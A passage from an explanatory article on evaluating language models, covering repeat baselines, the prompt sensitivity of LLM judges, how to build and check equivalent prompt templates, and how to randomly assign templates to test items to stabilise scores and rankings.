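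One explanation they offer is that a model may treat a lone sentence as text to continue rather than classify. They did not test this, so the lost points may include replies that contain no classification as well as wrong classifications.

### Running the same prompt twice

Models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, but even at zero, small differences in the hardware's calculations can change a reply. In Mehta's study, the models were given the same prompt five times and gave more than one answer in 42 per cent of cases.

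This randomness can look like an effect of wording. Even if five templates work equally well, their highest and lowest scores will almost always differ. If chance gave each score a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected gap would be 2.3 points, about the same as Qwen-2.5-72B's 2.4.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much responses varied between prompts and between runs of the same prompt. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model. Differences between runs accounted for 34 per cent of the variance in the number of ideas, and the prompt for 4 per cent. For the originality of the ideas, runs accounted for 11 per cent and the prompt for 36 per cent. Some prompts used different strategies, such as giving the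 model a creative persona, so 36 per cent overstates the effect of rewording alone. With only one run per prompt, they could not have separated the prompt's effect from chance.

A *repeat baseline* is one way to separate the effect of a new wording from chance. The evaluator runs the same prompt twice, counts how often the two answers differ, and compares this with how often answers differ between two wordings. Jiang and Zhai (2026) did this in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* with puzzles about the order of people in a line, which they reworded by, for example, changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy". With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 gave different answers on 6.3 per cent of puzzles when the prompt was repeated and on 14.3 per cent when the wording changed.

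It is tempting to subtract one figure from the other and call the remaining 8 points the effect of wording. This can be badly misleading when a model already disagrees with itself often. Here is an invented example with two models that answer yes-or-no questions. For both, the rewording reverses the model's usual answer on 20 per cent of the items:

| | Steady model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which the usual answer reverses | 20% | 20% |
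| Disagreement between two runs of one prompt | 2% | 40% |
| Disagreement between two wordings | 21.2% | 44% |
| Difference | 19.2 points | 4 points |

The noisy model's answers to the two wordings disagree 40 per cent of the time on items where its usual answer stays the same, and 60 per cent where its usual answer reverses. The overall disagreement between wordings is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44 per cent. Subtracting the 40 per cent baseline leaves 4 points, so the noisy model looks much less sensitive to wording than the steady one, although the rewording had the same effect on both.

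In this simple case, where every item is equally noisy,

difference = share of items reversed × (1 − 2 × repeat disagreement).

If the repeat disagreement is 50 per cent, the difference is zero however many answers the rewording reverses.

Something similar happened when Jiang and Zhai trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on ordering puzzles:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two runs of one prompt | 35.2% | 6.3% |
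| Disagreement between two wordings | 42.7% | 26.7% |
| Difference | 7.5 points | 20.4 points |

After training, the model changed its answer much less often when the prompt was reworded, although measured by the difference it became almost three times as sensitive to wording. Jiang and Zhai warn that the difference does not isolate the effect of wording, and it is better to report both rates. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, go further and do not interpret results with repeat agreement below 90 per cent.

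Even a change that clearly exceeds the repeat baseline may not have the cause an evaluator suspects. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested specific changes to medical prompts and found some that affected the answers more than a rerun did, but no more than an ordinary paraphrase.

### The judge has a prompt too

An LLM judge is itself a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts can also change with the wording or by chance. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the same comparison on the same answers, at temperature zero, changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2 per cent of the prompts. The overall score moved by only about a point because most of the changes cancelled out.

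A small shift in score can move a model several places in a crowded ranking. When Yorke placed one of the two models on a leaderboard with 27 others, the same judge, given the same instructions, ranked it 11th, 7th and 11th in three runs.

Yorke also shows that the baseline depends on which prompt the evaluator repeats. Asking the judge for a verdict without any reasoning changed 41.6 per cent of the outcomes. Repeated runs disagreed on 21.2 per cent of outcomes with the original instructions and 5.6 per cent with the new ones. The change therefore exceeds the first baseline by about 20 points and the second by 36. Yorke reports the average, 28 points, and recommends repeating every set-up. The new instructions also left out some of the original guidance, so this was more than a change of wording.

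*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewording a judge model's instructions changes how it ranks other models. A single judge scored four models under five wordings, with 100 samples per task. When it scored the correctness of answers to SQuAD v2 questions, the average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.18. Models changed position in 43 per cent of comparisons, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. When the judge rated the quality of replies in everyday conversations, the ranking was the same under every wording.

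The judge's individual verdicts were less consistent for the open-ended ratings, where the ranking never changed, than for correctness. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Averaged over five judge models, kappa was 0.28 for the open-ended ratings and 0.47 for correctness. The open-ended ranking may have stayed the same because the four models differed more in conversation than in answering factual questions.

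As a baseline for the verdicts, the researchers ran the same prompt five times at a temperature close to zero, which gave a kappa of 0.89. After rewording, the average kappa was 0.24 according to their text, or 0.40 according to their table. At a temperature of 0.7, however, repeating the same prompt gave a kappa of only 0.39. The researchers had no such baseline for the rankings, so it is unclear how many of the swaps on SQuAD v2 would have happened without rewording.

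An evaluator who uses a judge to compare templates should keep the judge's prompt the same for every template. Scoring the saved replies again with a reworded prompt then shows whether the result depends on the judge prompt's wording.

### Should format failures count against a model?

Whether to count format failures depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it measures knowledge of science, the scorer should accept a correct answer inside a code fence. If the replies go straight to a program that can only read plain JSON, the same answer should count as a failure. Even then, the test should resemble the real system. Mehta notes that some providers can force a model's output into a set format, which would prevent many of these failures.

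How the evaluator handles unreadable answers can decide which model wins. Suppose model A gives 100 readable answers, of which 70 are right. Model B gives 80 readable answers, of which 60 are right, and 20 that the scoring script can't read. If unreadable answers count as wrong, A leads by 70 per cent to 60. If the evaluator drops them, B leads by 75 to 70. If a person reads them instead, B's score could be anywhere from 60 to 80.

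Dropping unreadable answers is usually the worst of these options, because they are rarely a random sample. If a model runs out of space on hard questions, dropping those answers would inflate its score. Dropping answers can also bias a score downwards. When Feng and colleagues tested several LLM graders, between 79 and 89 per cent of the answers that the graders declined to judge were correct.

To find out whether A's answers are correct more often than B's, an evaluator should score the content of the replies and report separately how many could be parsed. It also helps if every template in the family asks for the same answer format, because changing the format can change the task. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), switching between multiple-choice and free-form answers changed accuracy by 64 points.

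## How is a set of equivalent prompts written and checked?

All the templates in a family have to set the same task. If one makes the task easier or changes the question slightly, the gap may change for that reason rather than because of the wording. Evaluators can get this wrong without noticing. One published benchmark included a template in which "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other four.

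### What has to stay the same

Five things should be the same in every template:

| Keep the same | A change that breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| The information given | One template mentions that the questions come from a medical exam |
| The answer options | One template adds "none of the above" |
| The required output | One template asks for a letter, another for the full text of the answer |
| The scoring rule | An LLM judge scores the replies to one template, a script scores the rest |
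| Permission to reason | One template asks for an explanation before the answer |

Equivalent prompts can vary in vocabulary, syntax, order, layout and length. Changing the order needs some care, because accuracy fell for every model when Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text.

The model's settings shouldn't change either. When Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reword questions in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, they keep everything else fixed, including the tools, the scoring and the settings for choosing words.

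### Why vary the length?

People's instructions to a model range from one line to a page. If every template in the family has about ten words, the check can't show whether model A would still lead with a longer prompt. Evaluators have to plan for variation in length, because ordinary paraphrasing produces little of it.

Changing only a prompt's length is hard. Most people lengthen a prompt by adding content, such as advice to read carefully, a reminder that only one option is right, or a repeat of the format rule. If scores differ between the short and long versions, any of these additions could be the cause.

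Subasic and colleagues had this problem when they searched 50 judge prompts for features that make different judge models agree more. Stricter format rules seemed to help, but the effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant once they held the prompts' other features fixed. Length had no clear effect, but it could still matter in a comparison of models, because they did not set the lengths deliberately and they measured agreement between judges rather than test scores.

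### Six templates for one test

Here is a family for a multiple-choice test, with three lengths and two phrasings. All six templates share this frame:

```
[instruction]

{question}
A. {option 1}
B. {option 2}
C. {option 3}
D. {option 4}

Reply with one letter only: A, B, C or D.
```

Only the instruction changes:

| Length | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short (7 words) | Choose the correct answer to this question. | Which option below answers the question correctly? |
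| Medium (20 words) | Below is a question followed by four possible answers, marked A to D. Choose the correct answer to the question. | You will see a question and then four options, lettered A to D. Which of them answers the question correctly? |
| Long (53 words) | Below is a question. After the question comes a list of four possible answers. Each possible answer is on a line of its own and is marked with a letter, and the letters run from A to D. Choose the correct answer to the question from the four possible answers in the list. | You will see a question and then four options. The options are listed under the question, one to a line, with a letter in front of each: A for the first, B for the second, C for the third and D for the fourth. Which of the four options answers the question correctly? |

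The last line of the frame is identical in every template because it fixes the form of the answer and rules out written reasoning. The long instructions are clumsy because they only describe what is already in the prompt. More natural padding would break one of the rules. For example, "This is a test of your knowledge" adds information, and "think it through first" invites reasoning.

Even here, length is not the only difference, because the long templates also mention the letters more often and put more text before the question. Using two phrasings at each length helps narrow down the cause. If A's lead shrinks under both long templates, length is a plausible explanation. If it shrinks under only one, something specific to that template's text is more likely.

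### Two faulty templates

This instruction looks like a harmless variant of the first short one:

```
Choose the correct answer to this question. Be careful: the
option that looks right at first is often wrong.
```

The second sentence is a hint. It could help on trick questions and hurt on easy ones, where the option that looks right at first is right. A model that follows advice closely would also change its answers more than one that ignores it. The hint could therefore change the gap between the models even if neither is sensitive to phrasing.

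The other fault affects tests with yes-or-no answers. Suppose that the items are statements, and most templates ask:

```
Is this statement correct? Reply YES or NO.
```

One template asks instead:

```
Does this statement contain a mistake? Reply YES or NO.
```

Both templates ask about the same fact, but YES means the opposite in the second. If the scoring script uses one answer key for both, it marks every correct reply to the second template as wrong. A model with 90 per cent accuracy then scores 90 under the first template and 10 under the second, while one with 70 per cent accuracy scores 70 and 30, so the better model's 20-point lead becomes a 20-point deficit. If one template in five has this fault and each is used on a fifth of the items, the models score 74 and 62, and the lead shrinks from 20 points to 12.

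Reversing the answer key for that template would fix the scoring, but the template would still fit poorly in the set because it also tests whether the model has understood the reversal.

### Rules, models and people

A rule-based program edits text by, for instance, changing capital letters or adding spaces. This takes little computation and rarely changes the meaning, but such a program can't find a new way to phrase an instruction. *PromptSuite*, a free tool by Habba, Dahan and colleagues (2025), uses rules to change the formatting and a language model to reword the instruction. It splits a prompt into the instruction, the layout, the worked examples and the item, and users choose which parts to vary.

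Two people checked 100 of the reworded instructions and found that 96 per cent kept their meaning. One of the failures changed "sentiment" to "emotional tone" in a task about sentiment. Others left out an opening line that told the model it was an expert.

Some of the tool's options don't belong in a template family, because inserting typos, swapping the worked examples or adding related text to the item changes the information the model receives. Habba and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 20 to 50 per cent across their variations, but they varied the worked examples as well as the wording, and used only 50 questions.

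Mizrahi and colleagues tried three ways of getting paraphrases from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The simplest was to ask it to rephrase the original instruction. In the second, the model described the task and then wrote instructions for it. The third split this work into three separate requests and also used examples of inputs and outputs. A member of the team then checked about 5,000 results by hand. These are the percentages that passed:

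| Method | LMENTRY | BIG-bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the instruction | 88.5 | 85.4 |
| Describe the task, then write | 96.0 | 81.3 |
| Three separate requests | 78.8 | 85.9 |
| All methods | 90.0 | 84.5 |

No method was best on both benchmarks, LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard. A second person checked 375 of the paraphrases and agreed with the first checker on 95 per cent of those for LMENTRY and 92 per cent of those for BIG-bench Hard.

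A small family of such paraphrases is worth checking by hand, since reading six short instructions takes a few minutes. If each of six templates has a 90 per cent chance of being valid, and the faults are independent, the chance that all six are valid is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. If each has an 84.5 per cent chance, it is 36 per cent. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that there is no need to check by hand, which may be true with about 200 paraphrases per task, because a few bad ones hardly affect the average.

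Automatic filters are unreliable for some kinds of rewording. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people label 4,452 paraphrases written by two language models, then compared several filters with those labels. Among the paraphrases accepted by filtering, 93 per cent of those that made the style more formal were good, compared with 67 per cent of those that used synonyms and 43 per cent of those that switched between active and passive voice. The last figure was low partly because the models often changed other words or left things out.

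Combining several checks works better. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini rewrites a question, and a program discards any rewrite that shares 80 per cent or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checks that the meaning is the same, and a smaller model checks that the original and the rewrite logically follow from each other. Five people judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the automatic checks on 92 to 98 per cent of pairs, depending on the test.

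People can write the templates themselves, but they make mistakes too, such as the reversed template mentioned at the start of this section.

### Do models favour wordings from their own family?

In that last study, an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote and checked the rewordings, and OpenAI models were among those tested. If models follow prompts written in their own style more accurately, the OpenAI models would have an advantage. Faghih and colleagues repeated the checking step with GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini and got much the same results. But those are also OpenAI models, and GPT-4.1-mini still wrote the rewordings, so this doesn't rule out such an advantage.

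The evidence on whether models favour themselves when they write the prompt wordings is indirect, because it comes from studies in which models wrote whole test items and not just the instructions around them. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) had three models write translation tests and grade the answers. The models favoured themselves, sometimes enough to change the ranking. The bias was smaller when an independent program did the grading, so only part of it came from writing the test. *Silencer* (2025) also reports self-bias in tests that models write, although some models showed the reverse.

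*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, found that models scored an average of only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by a model from their own family, but the difference varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 scored 25.5 points higher on its own family's tasks than on the rest and GPT-5.4-mini scored 28.2 points higher, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.5 points lower. Some of this variation may reflect how hard each family's tasks were.

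*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing models on the same test. GPT models scored 0.5 points below the other models on the test GPT wrote, Gemini models scored 0.2 below on Gemini's, and Claude models scored 2 above on Claude's. The study concludes from this that there is no bias, but the comparison depends on how good the models are in general, so a weak family could have an advantage on its own test and still score below the others.

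It is still unknown whether a model gains from templates written in its own family's style. A better test has two models each write a set of wordings, runs both models on both sets, and checks for a model-by-wording interaction. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) used this design with GPT and Claude, but to reword mathematical statements rather than prompt templates.

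The simplest precaution is to have the prompts written by a person or model outside the comparison. Subasic and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write their variants, and none of the five judges in their main experiment was a Claude model. If that isn't possible, two competing models can each write half of the templates. The evaluator can then check whether the gap between their scores depends on which model wrote the template.

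### JudgeSense and its faults

JudgeSense, by Bellibatlu and colleagues, measures whether an LLM judge gives the same verdict when its instructions are reworded. The current version has 880 items. In 250 of them the judge decides whether a statement is true, in 250 it rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, in 250 it picks the more relevant of two passages, and in 130 it picks the better of two answers.

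Each of the four tasks has five templates, and each item runs under two of them. The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items that get the same verdict both times:

JSS = items with matching verdicts / items with verdicts under both templates.

If 225 of 250 verdicts match, the score is 0.9. Despite the name, a high score means the judge is not very sensitive. An unreadable reply counts as a mismatch, and the score excludes items that the judge refuses to assess.

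Bellibatlu and colleagues compared how often each of 25 judges agreed with itself when a prompt was reworded and when it was repeated unchanged. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better answer and 3.4 for relevance. Much of the loss for coherence came from its five-point scale, which makes small disagreements visible. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points.

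A program runs four checks on the templates:

- Both templates in a pair allow the same set of answers.
- No template reverses the meaning of the answers.
- Each template names the quality that the judge has to assess.
- The two templates in a pair are not almost identical.

The second check exists because of a fault in an earlier version from April 2026. One of its templates read "Does this response contain factual errors? Answer NO (accurate) or YES (has errors)", while the other four used YES for accurate. Eight of the nine judges in that version changed their verdict on about 37 per cent of the factual pairs. This uniformity revealed the fault in the test, because different models are unlikely to be equally sensitive to wording.

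GPT-4o-mini had already checked those templates and accepted 494 of the 500 pairs as equivalent. Judging by the published figures, about 50 of the 125 factual pairs contained the reversed template, and GPT-4o-mini rejected only 6 of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues have since withdrawn the data behind this version, so the count is only a rough guide.

When they rebuilt the benchmark, they introduced another fault, which they found in their own checks. Five templates make ten pairs, and the program went through these in a fixed order while the items alternated between correct and incorrect answers. Because ten is even, the first pair always appeared with a correct answer, the second with an incorrect one, and so on, which meant that the right verdict could be inferred from the template pair.

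Two of the templates also ended up with a 75–25 split between correct and incorrect answers. Going through the pairs in the obvious order (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and so on) produces this split for templates 2 and 4, in opposite directions. A judge that always said YES, whatever the wording, would have been right 75 per cent of the time under one template and 25 per cent under the other, and the 50-point difference would have looked like an effect of wording.

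The current version shuffles the template pairs separately for each right answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues found the fault by asking how well a judge with no understanding could score, and recommend this check to others. On the current items, always choosing the first option scores 50 per cent, and always choosing the longer one scores between 48 and 51 per cent.

Templates that pass the checks can still differ in ways that matter. Two of the five relevance templates ask for A or B without telling the model to reply with only the letter. The program warns about these templates but does not reject them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were unreadable 33 per cent of the time on one side of the relevance pairs and 12 per cent on the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues decided that the model's result could not be interpreted as sensitivity to wording.

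They also acknowledge that checks of this kind can't prove that two wordings call for the same judgement. No person or model rated the 40 template pairs in the current version, so their equivalence is an assumption. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Fact-check the statement below" pass all four checks, but a reader told to fact-check a statement might look harder for mistakes.

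### How strict should "equivalent" be?

The choice of checking model affects how many paraphrases are kept. Faghih and colleagues kept an average of 8.4 per GSM8K question when GPT-4.1-mini was the only checker. The average fell to 7.3 when paraphrases also had to pass a check by GPT-5, and to 4.4 when the second checker was GPT-5.4-mini instead.

Stricter checking can also make a model look less sensitive to wording. Faghih and colleagues counted how often a model's result on the original question differed from its most common result across the paraphrases. When GPT-5 also had to approve the paraphrases, the rate fell from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini but only from 13.7 to 13.1 per cent for LLaMA-3 8B. Faulty paraphrases may have caused much of the apparent sensitivity of GPT-4.1-mini, the stronger model, since it made few other errors.

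Similarity scores alone can't establish that prompts are equivalent. Subasic and colleagues used a program to rate how close their prompts were in meaning, and the average score was 0.93 out of 1. The scores did not predict how well a judge's verdicts agreed, but nearly all of them fell between 0.92 and 0.95, so there was little variation from which to detect a relationship. People who rated whether two prompts set the same task gave an average of 76 out of 100.

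In one pair from Subasic and colleagues, the original prompt asks whether a reply is "understandable", and the variant asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". They treat the two as having the same content and suggest that the longer phrase only implies a higher standard. But it arguably states one, because a dense technical explanation could be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

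For a test with an answer key, a practical rule is that a careful reader should give the same right answer to every item, in the same form, under every template, and that no template should offer extra help in finding it. The six templates above meet this rule, while the reversed question fails the first part and the hint fails the second. Requiring prompts to have exactly the same implications would be less practical, because it would leave little except near-copies and make the check too easy to pass.

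This rule doesn't work for ratings, because the instruction helps to define the right answer. An evaluator can ask several people whether the wordings set the same task, but the wordings may produce different ratings even if everyone says the task is the same. Subasic and colleagues cite a study in which human annotators confirmed that reworded guidelines described the same task, but the agreement between their annotations still fell from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72.

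## How are prompts assigned to test items at random?

Before running any model, the evaluator randomly assigns one template to each item and records the assignments in a table. The evaluator uses this table for every model. With 500 items and the six templates from the previous section, each model answers only 500 prompts, 83 or 84 with each template.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the templates and number them from 1 to 6.
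2. Group the items by subject and correct answer. One group might hold all the chemistry questions whose answer is B.
3. Choose and record a seed, which is a number that fixes the output of a random number generator. Shuffle each group, then deal out the templates in rotation (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, 2 and so on). Start from a random template, and carry the rotation on from one group to the next.
4. Use the resulting table of items and templates for every model.
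5. Save the template number with each answer.
6. Report the gap over all items and the gap under each template.

Step 3 takes a few lines of Python:

```
rng = Random(2026)             # the recorded seed
position = rng.randrange(6)    # random starting template
for group in groups:
    rng.shuffle(group)
    for item in group:
        table[item] = position % 6 + 1
        position += 1
```

Every item has a one-in-six chance of getting each template, and the templates end up with almost equal numbers of items.

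### What goes wrong without each step

If the templates aren't frozen, an evaluator can remove the ones that lower a favoured model's score, perhaps without meaning to. Dropping a template after seeing the scores is sometimes reasonable. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) tested nine open models under ten prompts, and one prompt lowered every model's accuracy on two multiple-choice tests. It contained conflicting instructions to reply with only a single letter and to finish with the words "The best answer is". The researchers excluded it from their analysis and said so. An evaluator who finds a fault this late should drop the template for every model and publish the results with and without it.

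Without the grouping, chance decides how the correct answers are spread across the templates. Suppose a quarter of the 500 correct answers are A, and a weak model always replies A. It should score 25 per cent under every template. With a simple random draw, its score under any one template would typically be 4 or 5 points too high or too low, which could look like an effect of wording. For tests without lettered options, the evaluator can group items by subject or difficulty.

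Skipping the shuffle is risky because test files are often ordered. If the questions come in sets of six that get steadily harder, template 6 always gets the hardest one. A similar coincidence between two regular patterns produced the JudgeSense assignment that revealed the right answers. Restarting the rotation in each group causes the smaller problem of uneven counts. With 20 groups of 25 items, template 1 would get five items from every group and each other template four, for totals of 100 and 80.

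The evaluator should choose the random seed before seeing any scores, because they could otherwise try ten seeds and publish the result they like best. Recording the seed lets other people rebuild the table of which prompt goes with which item.

If each model gets its own random table of template assignments, two models will get the same template on only about one item in six, so wording effects that they share no longer cancel item by item. Comparing models A and B under template 3 would also mean comparing their scores on different sets of questions, one of which might be easier.

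Without the template numbers, the evaluator can't calculate the gap under each template or identify a faulty one. The log should also include failed requests. If long prompts time out more often on hard questions and the evaluator drops the items that timed out, the long templates will look better than they are.

Finally, the overall gap between two models can hide a large interaction between model and template. In the earlier example, the two models tied on average, but each led under one template.

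### Four designs compared

Giving each item one random template is the cheapest way to include several wordings. An evaluator who can afford more can repeat the test and move every item on to the next template each time. With three templates, the rotation looks like this:

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P |
| 3 | R | P | Q |

After the last run, every item has met every template. This is how the rotation compares with the other designs, for 500 items and six templates:

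| Design | Prompts per model | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One template for all items | 500 | The gap under that wording only |
| One random template per item | 500 | The average gap over the family, and a rough gap under each template |
| Rotation over several runs | 500 per run, 3,000 for all six | The same, more precisely with each run, and which items change between right and wrong |
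| Crossed design | 3,000 | The gap under every template on the same items, and which items change |

A complete rotation uses the same prompts as a crossed design but in a different order, so the evaluator can stop after two or three runs and still have a balanced test. The rotation also spreads the effect of a model update equally across the templates. In a crossed design that runs one template at a time, an update halfway through would affect only the later templates, and the change would look like an effect of wording.

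All of these designs need a repeat baseline, in which the same wording is run more than once, to show whether an item's result changed because of the wording or by chance.

JudgeSense falls between the designs, since each item runs under two of five templates. Template pairs were assigned to items at random, so the groups of items should be alike on average, and a difference between two templates' average scores is a fair estimate of the effect of the wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that templates can't be compared at all because each item runs under only one pair, but that seems too strict. The estimate is still rough, because each pair has only about 25 items in the larger tasks. Estimates are also rough when each item gets one random template, because the gap under each of six templates is based on a different set of 83 or 84 items.

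For a test of short multiple-choice questions, the crossed design may cost so little that there is no reason to use another. When each item is a long agent task, the evaluator may be able to afford only one random template per item.

### Why mixing templates makes a score steadier

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, explain the benefit through the covariance between items. Suppose that an evaluator picks one template at random and uses it for all m items. The variance of the model's score, meaning how much the score would vary with the choice of template, is

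Var(score) = (1/m²) × (sum of the items' variances + 2 × sum of the covariances of all pairs of items).

Two items have a positive covariance if the model tends to get both right under some templates and both wrong under others. A template that suits the model creates positive covariance because it improves the model's accuracy on many items at once.

The formula is easier to read if every item has the same variance v and every pair has the same correlation r:

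Var(score) = (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

As the test grows, the variance shrinks towards zero if r is zero, but never falls below v × r if r is positive. With 500 items and a v of 0.2, raising the correlation r from zero to 0.01 increases the score's standard deviation from 2.0 points to 4.9 points.

Random assignment lowers r, because two items no longer have to share a template. Some templates help the model and others hurt it, so their effects partly cancel across items, and the score ends up near the model's average over the whole family of templates. The score still depends on wording, since a different family could have a different average.

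Li and colleagues measured these correlations on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and Winogrande:

| | HellaSwag, fixed | HellaSwag, random | Winogrande, fixed | Winogrande, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between items | 0.457 | 0.119 | 0.177 | 0.091 |
| Correlation between runs | 0.213 | 0.161 | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Variance of an item | 0.204 | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.198 |

As expected from the argument, the correlation between items fell most, and the variance of single items hardly changed. The correlation between runs fell less because separate runs already had different settings.

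However, these correlations are puzzlingly large. With the study's 100 items, an average correlation of 0.457 would give the score a standard deviation of 31 points, and 0.119 would give 16, but the study reports only about 2 to 5 points for single runs. The table must therefore measure something other than the r in the formula, perhaps an average that ignores the sign of each correlation. It supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

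### How many runs does it save?

Li and colleagues also measured how many runs they had to average to bring the standard deviation of that average down to 2 points. They needed about 6.5 runs when they varied one feature of the prompt between runs, and about 3 when they varied several features at random for every item.

The second method settled faster than the first, but only partly because it assigned prompts to individual items at random. It also varied more features. An intermediate version, which varied several features between runs but not between items, also settled faster than the first method.

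The features were not all wording, either. Li and colleagues randomised four things:

- the worked examples in the prompt;
- the labels on the options, such as A or (1);
- the prompt format, meaning the short phrases that introduce the question, the options and the answer;
- the task description, meaning the instruction and a line asking the model to work step by step.

Worked examples and option labels must stay the same within a template family, so the task descriptions are the closest match. One version is "choose the most reasonable continuation" and another is "select the most logical continuation".

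The study's results on its two strongest models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, also come from varying the worked examples. Over eight sets of examples, their scores on three tests varied by 7 to 12 points. Li and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the best and worst set for each model on each test, but eight sets make 28 possible pairs, and the most extreme pair will often look significant by chance. Four of the six p-values were between 0.014 and 0.047, which is weak evidence when the pair compared was chosen for having the largest difference.

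### Does it make rankings safer?

For a comparison of models, the risk that matters is that the weaker model comes out ahead. Li and colleagues call this the *observed reversal probability*. Let d be the true difference between two models, and let s be the standard deviation of the measured gap as the prompt settings change:

s = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B),

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two models' scores and ρ is the correlation between them. If the measured gap follows a normal distribution,

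reversal probability = Φ(−|d| / s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The published formula has no minus sign, which must be a misprint. If the true lead is 4 points and s is also 4, the probability of a reversal is Φ(−1), or 16 per cent, but the printed formula gives Φ(1), or 84 per cent. The printed version would also make a reversal more likely as the true lead grew. The study's graphs have a scale from 0 to 0.5, which fits the formula with the minus sign, so the calculations behind them were probably right.

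Wording effects that both models share are harmless because they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If both models' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and their correlation ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference, s, is 4 points and the risk of reversing a 4-point lead is 16 per cent. If the scores vary independently, s rises to 5.7 points and the risk to 24 per cent.

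Nobody knows the true difference d in practice, so Li and colleagues plot the reversal probability for a range of values of d and report the area under the curve. A smaller area means a more stable ranking. With the corrected formula, the area is about 0.4 × s, where s is the standard deviation of the gap, so a 20 per cent smaller area means a 20 per cent smaller standard deviation.

The study gives areas for four tests (HellaSwag, Winogrande, BIG-bench Hard and MMLU-Pro), calculated from pairs of four open models. These are the averages over the tests:

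| What varied | Same setting for all items | Random setting per item | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0.0715 | 0.0453 | 37% |
| Option labels | 0.0913 | 0.0610 | 33% |
| Prompt format | 0.0457 | 0.0350 | 24% |
| Task description | 0.0381 | 0.0291 | 24% |
| All four | 0.0624 | 0.0481 | 23% |

Random assignment made the ranking more stable for every feature on every test. But the task description had caused the least instability, and randomising it improved stability the least, by 0.009, compared with 0.026 for worked examples and 0.030 for option labels. An evaluator who randomises only the wording of the task description can therefore expect to save fewer runs than the headline figure.

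On HellaSwag, randomising the task description reduced the area by 15 per cent, from 0.0260 to 0.0220, which is a 28 per cent reduction in variance. Random assignment removes most of the variation that comes from a template helping or hurting a model across the whole test, but not the variation from single items that a model gets right under one wording and wrong under another. Most of the instability on this test therefore probably came from single items, and reducing it would take more items or more templates per item.

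Oddly, varying all four features at once produced less instability than varying the option labels alone, which would not happen if the effects simply added up. Li and colleagues treat the features as independent but acknowledge that they may interact.

### Drawing a new test for every run

Lior, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *SEAM*, randomise by run instead of by item. SEAM is a benchmark of six datasets in which a model has to combine information from several documents, for instance to summarise a set of news articles. Each run makes five random choices:

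- one of 20 paraphrases of the instruction;
- the order of the documents;
- three worked examples from a pool of five;
- the order of those examples;
- up to 100 items from the dataset.

The researchers test all the models on the same draw and repeat the process ten times. They then report each model's average and standard deviation, and a measure of how reliably it beats the model ranked below it.

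The reasoning behind random assignment comes from the philosopher Edouard Machery's work on replication. Some features of an experiment, such as which model the researchers test, are supposed to affect the result. Others are arbitrary, and a finding that depends on them has little value. Machery advises researchers to sample the arbitrary features again each time they repeat the experiment.

The comparison covered seven open models. On FuseReviews, which asks for a summary of customer reviews, Mistral-7B averaged 77.5 with a standard deviation of 1.7, and the much larger Llama 3-70B averaged 76.8 with a standard deviation of 1.6. A single draw of prompts could easily have reversed their order. On MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from several articles, Llama 3-70B averaged 57.3 and Llama 3-8B averaged 49.4, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.9.

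These standard deviations indicate how far a single run can be trusted, but not how much of the variation comes from the wording. The instruction, documents, examples and items all change together, and the models' outputs were also sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Ten runs can use at most half of the 20 paraphrases, mostly once each, so SEAM can't give a reliable estimate of the gap for each wording either.

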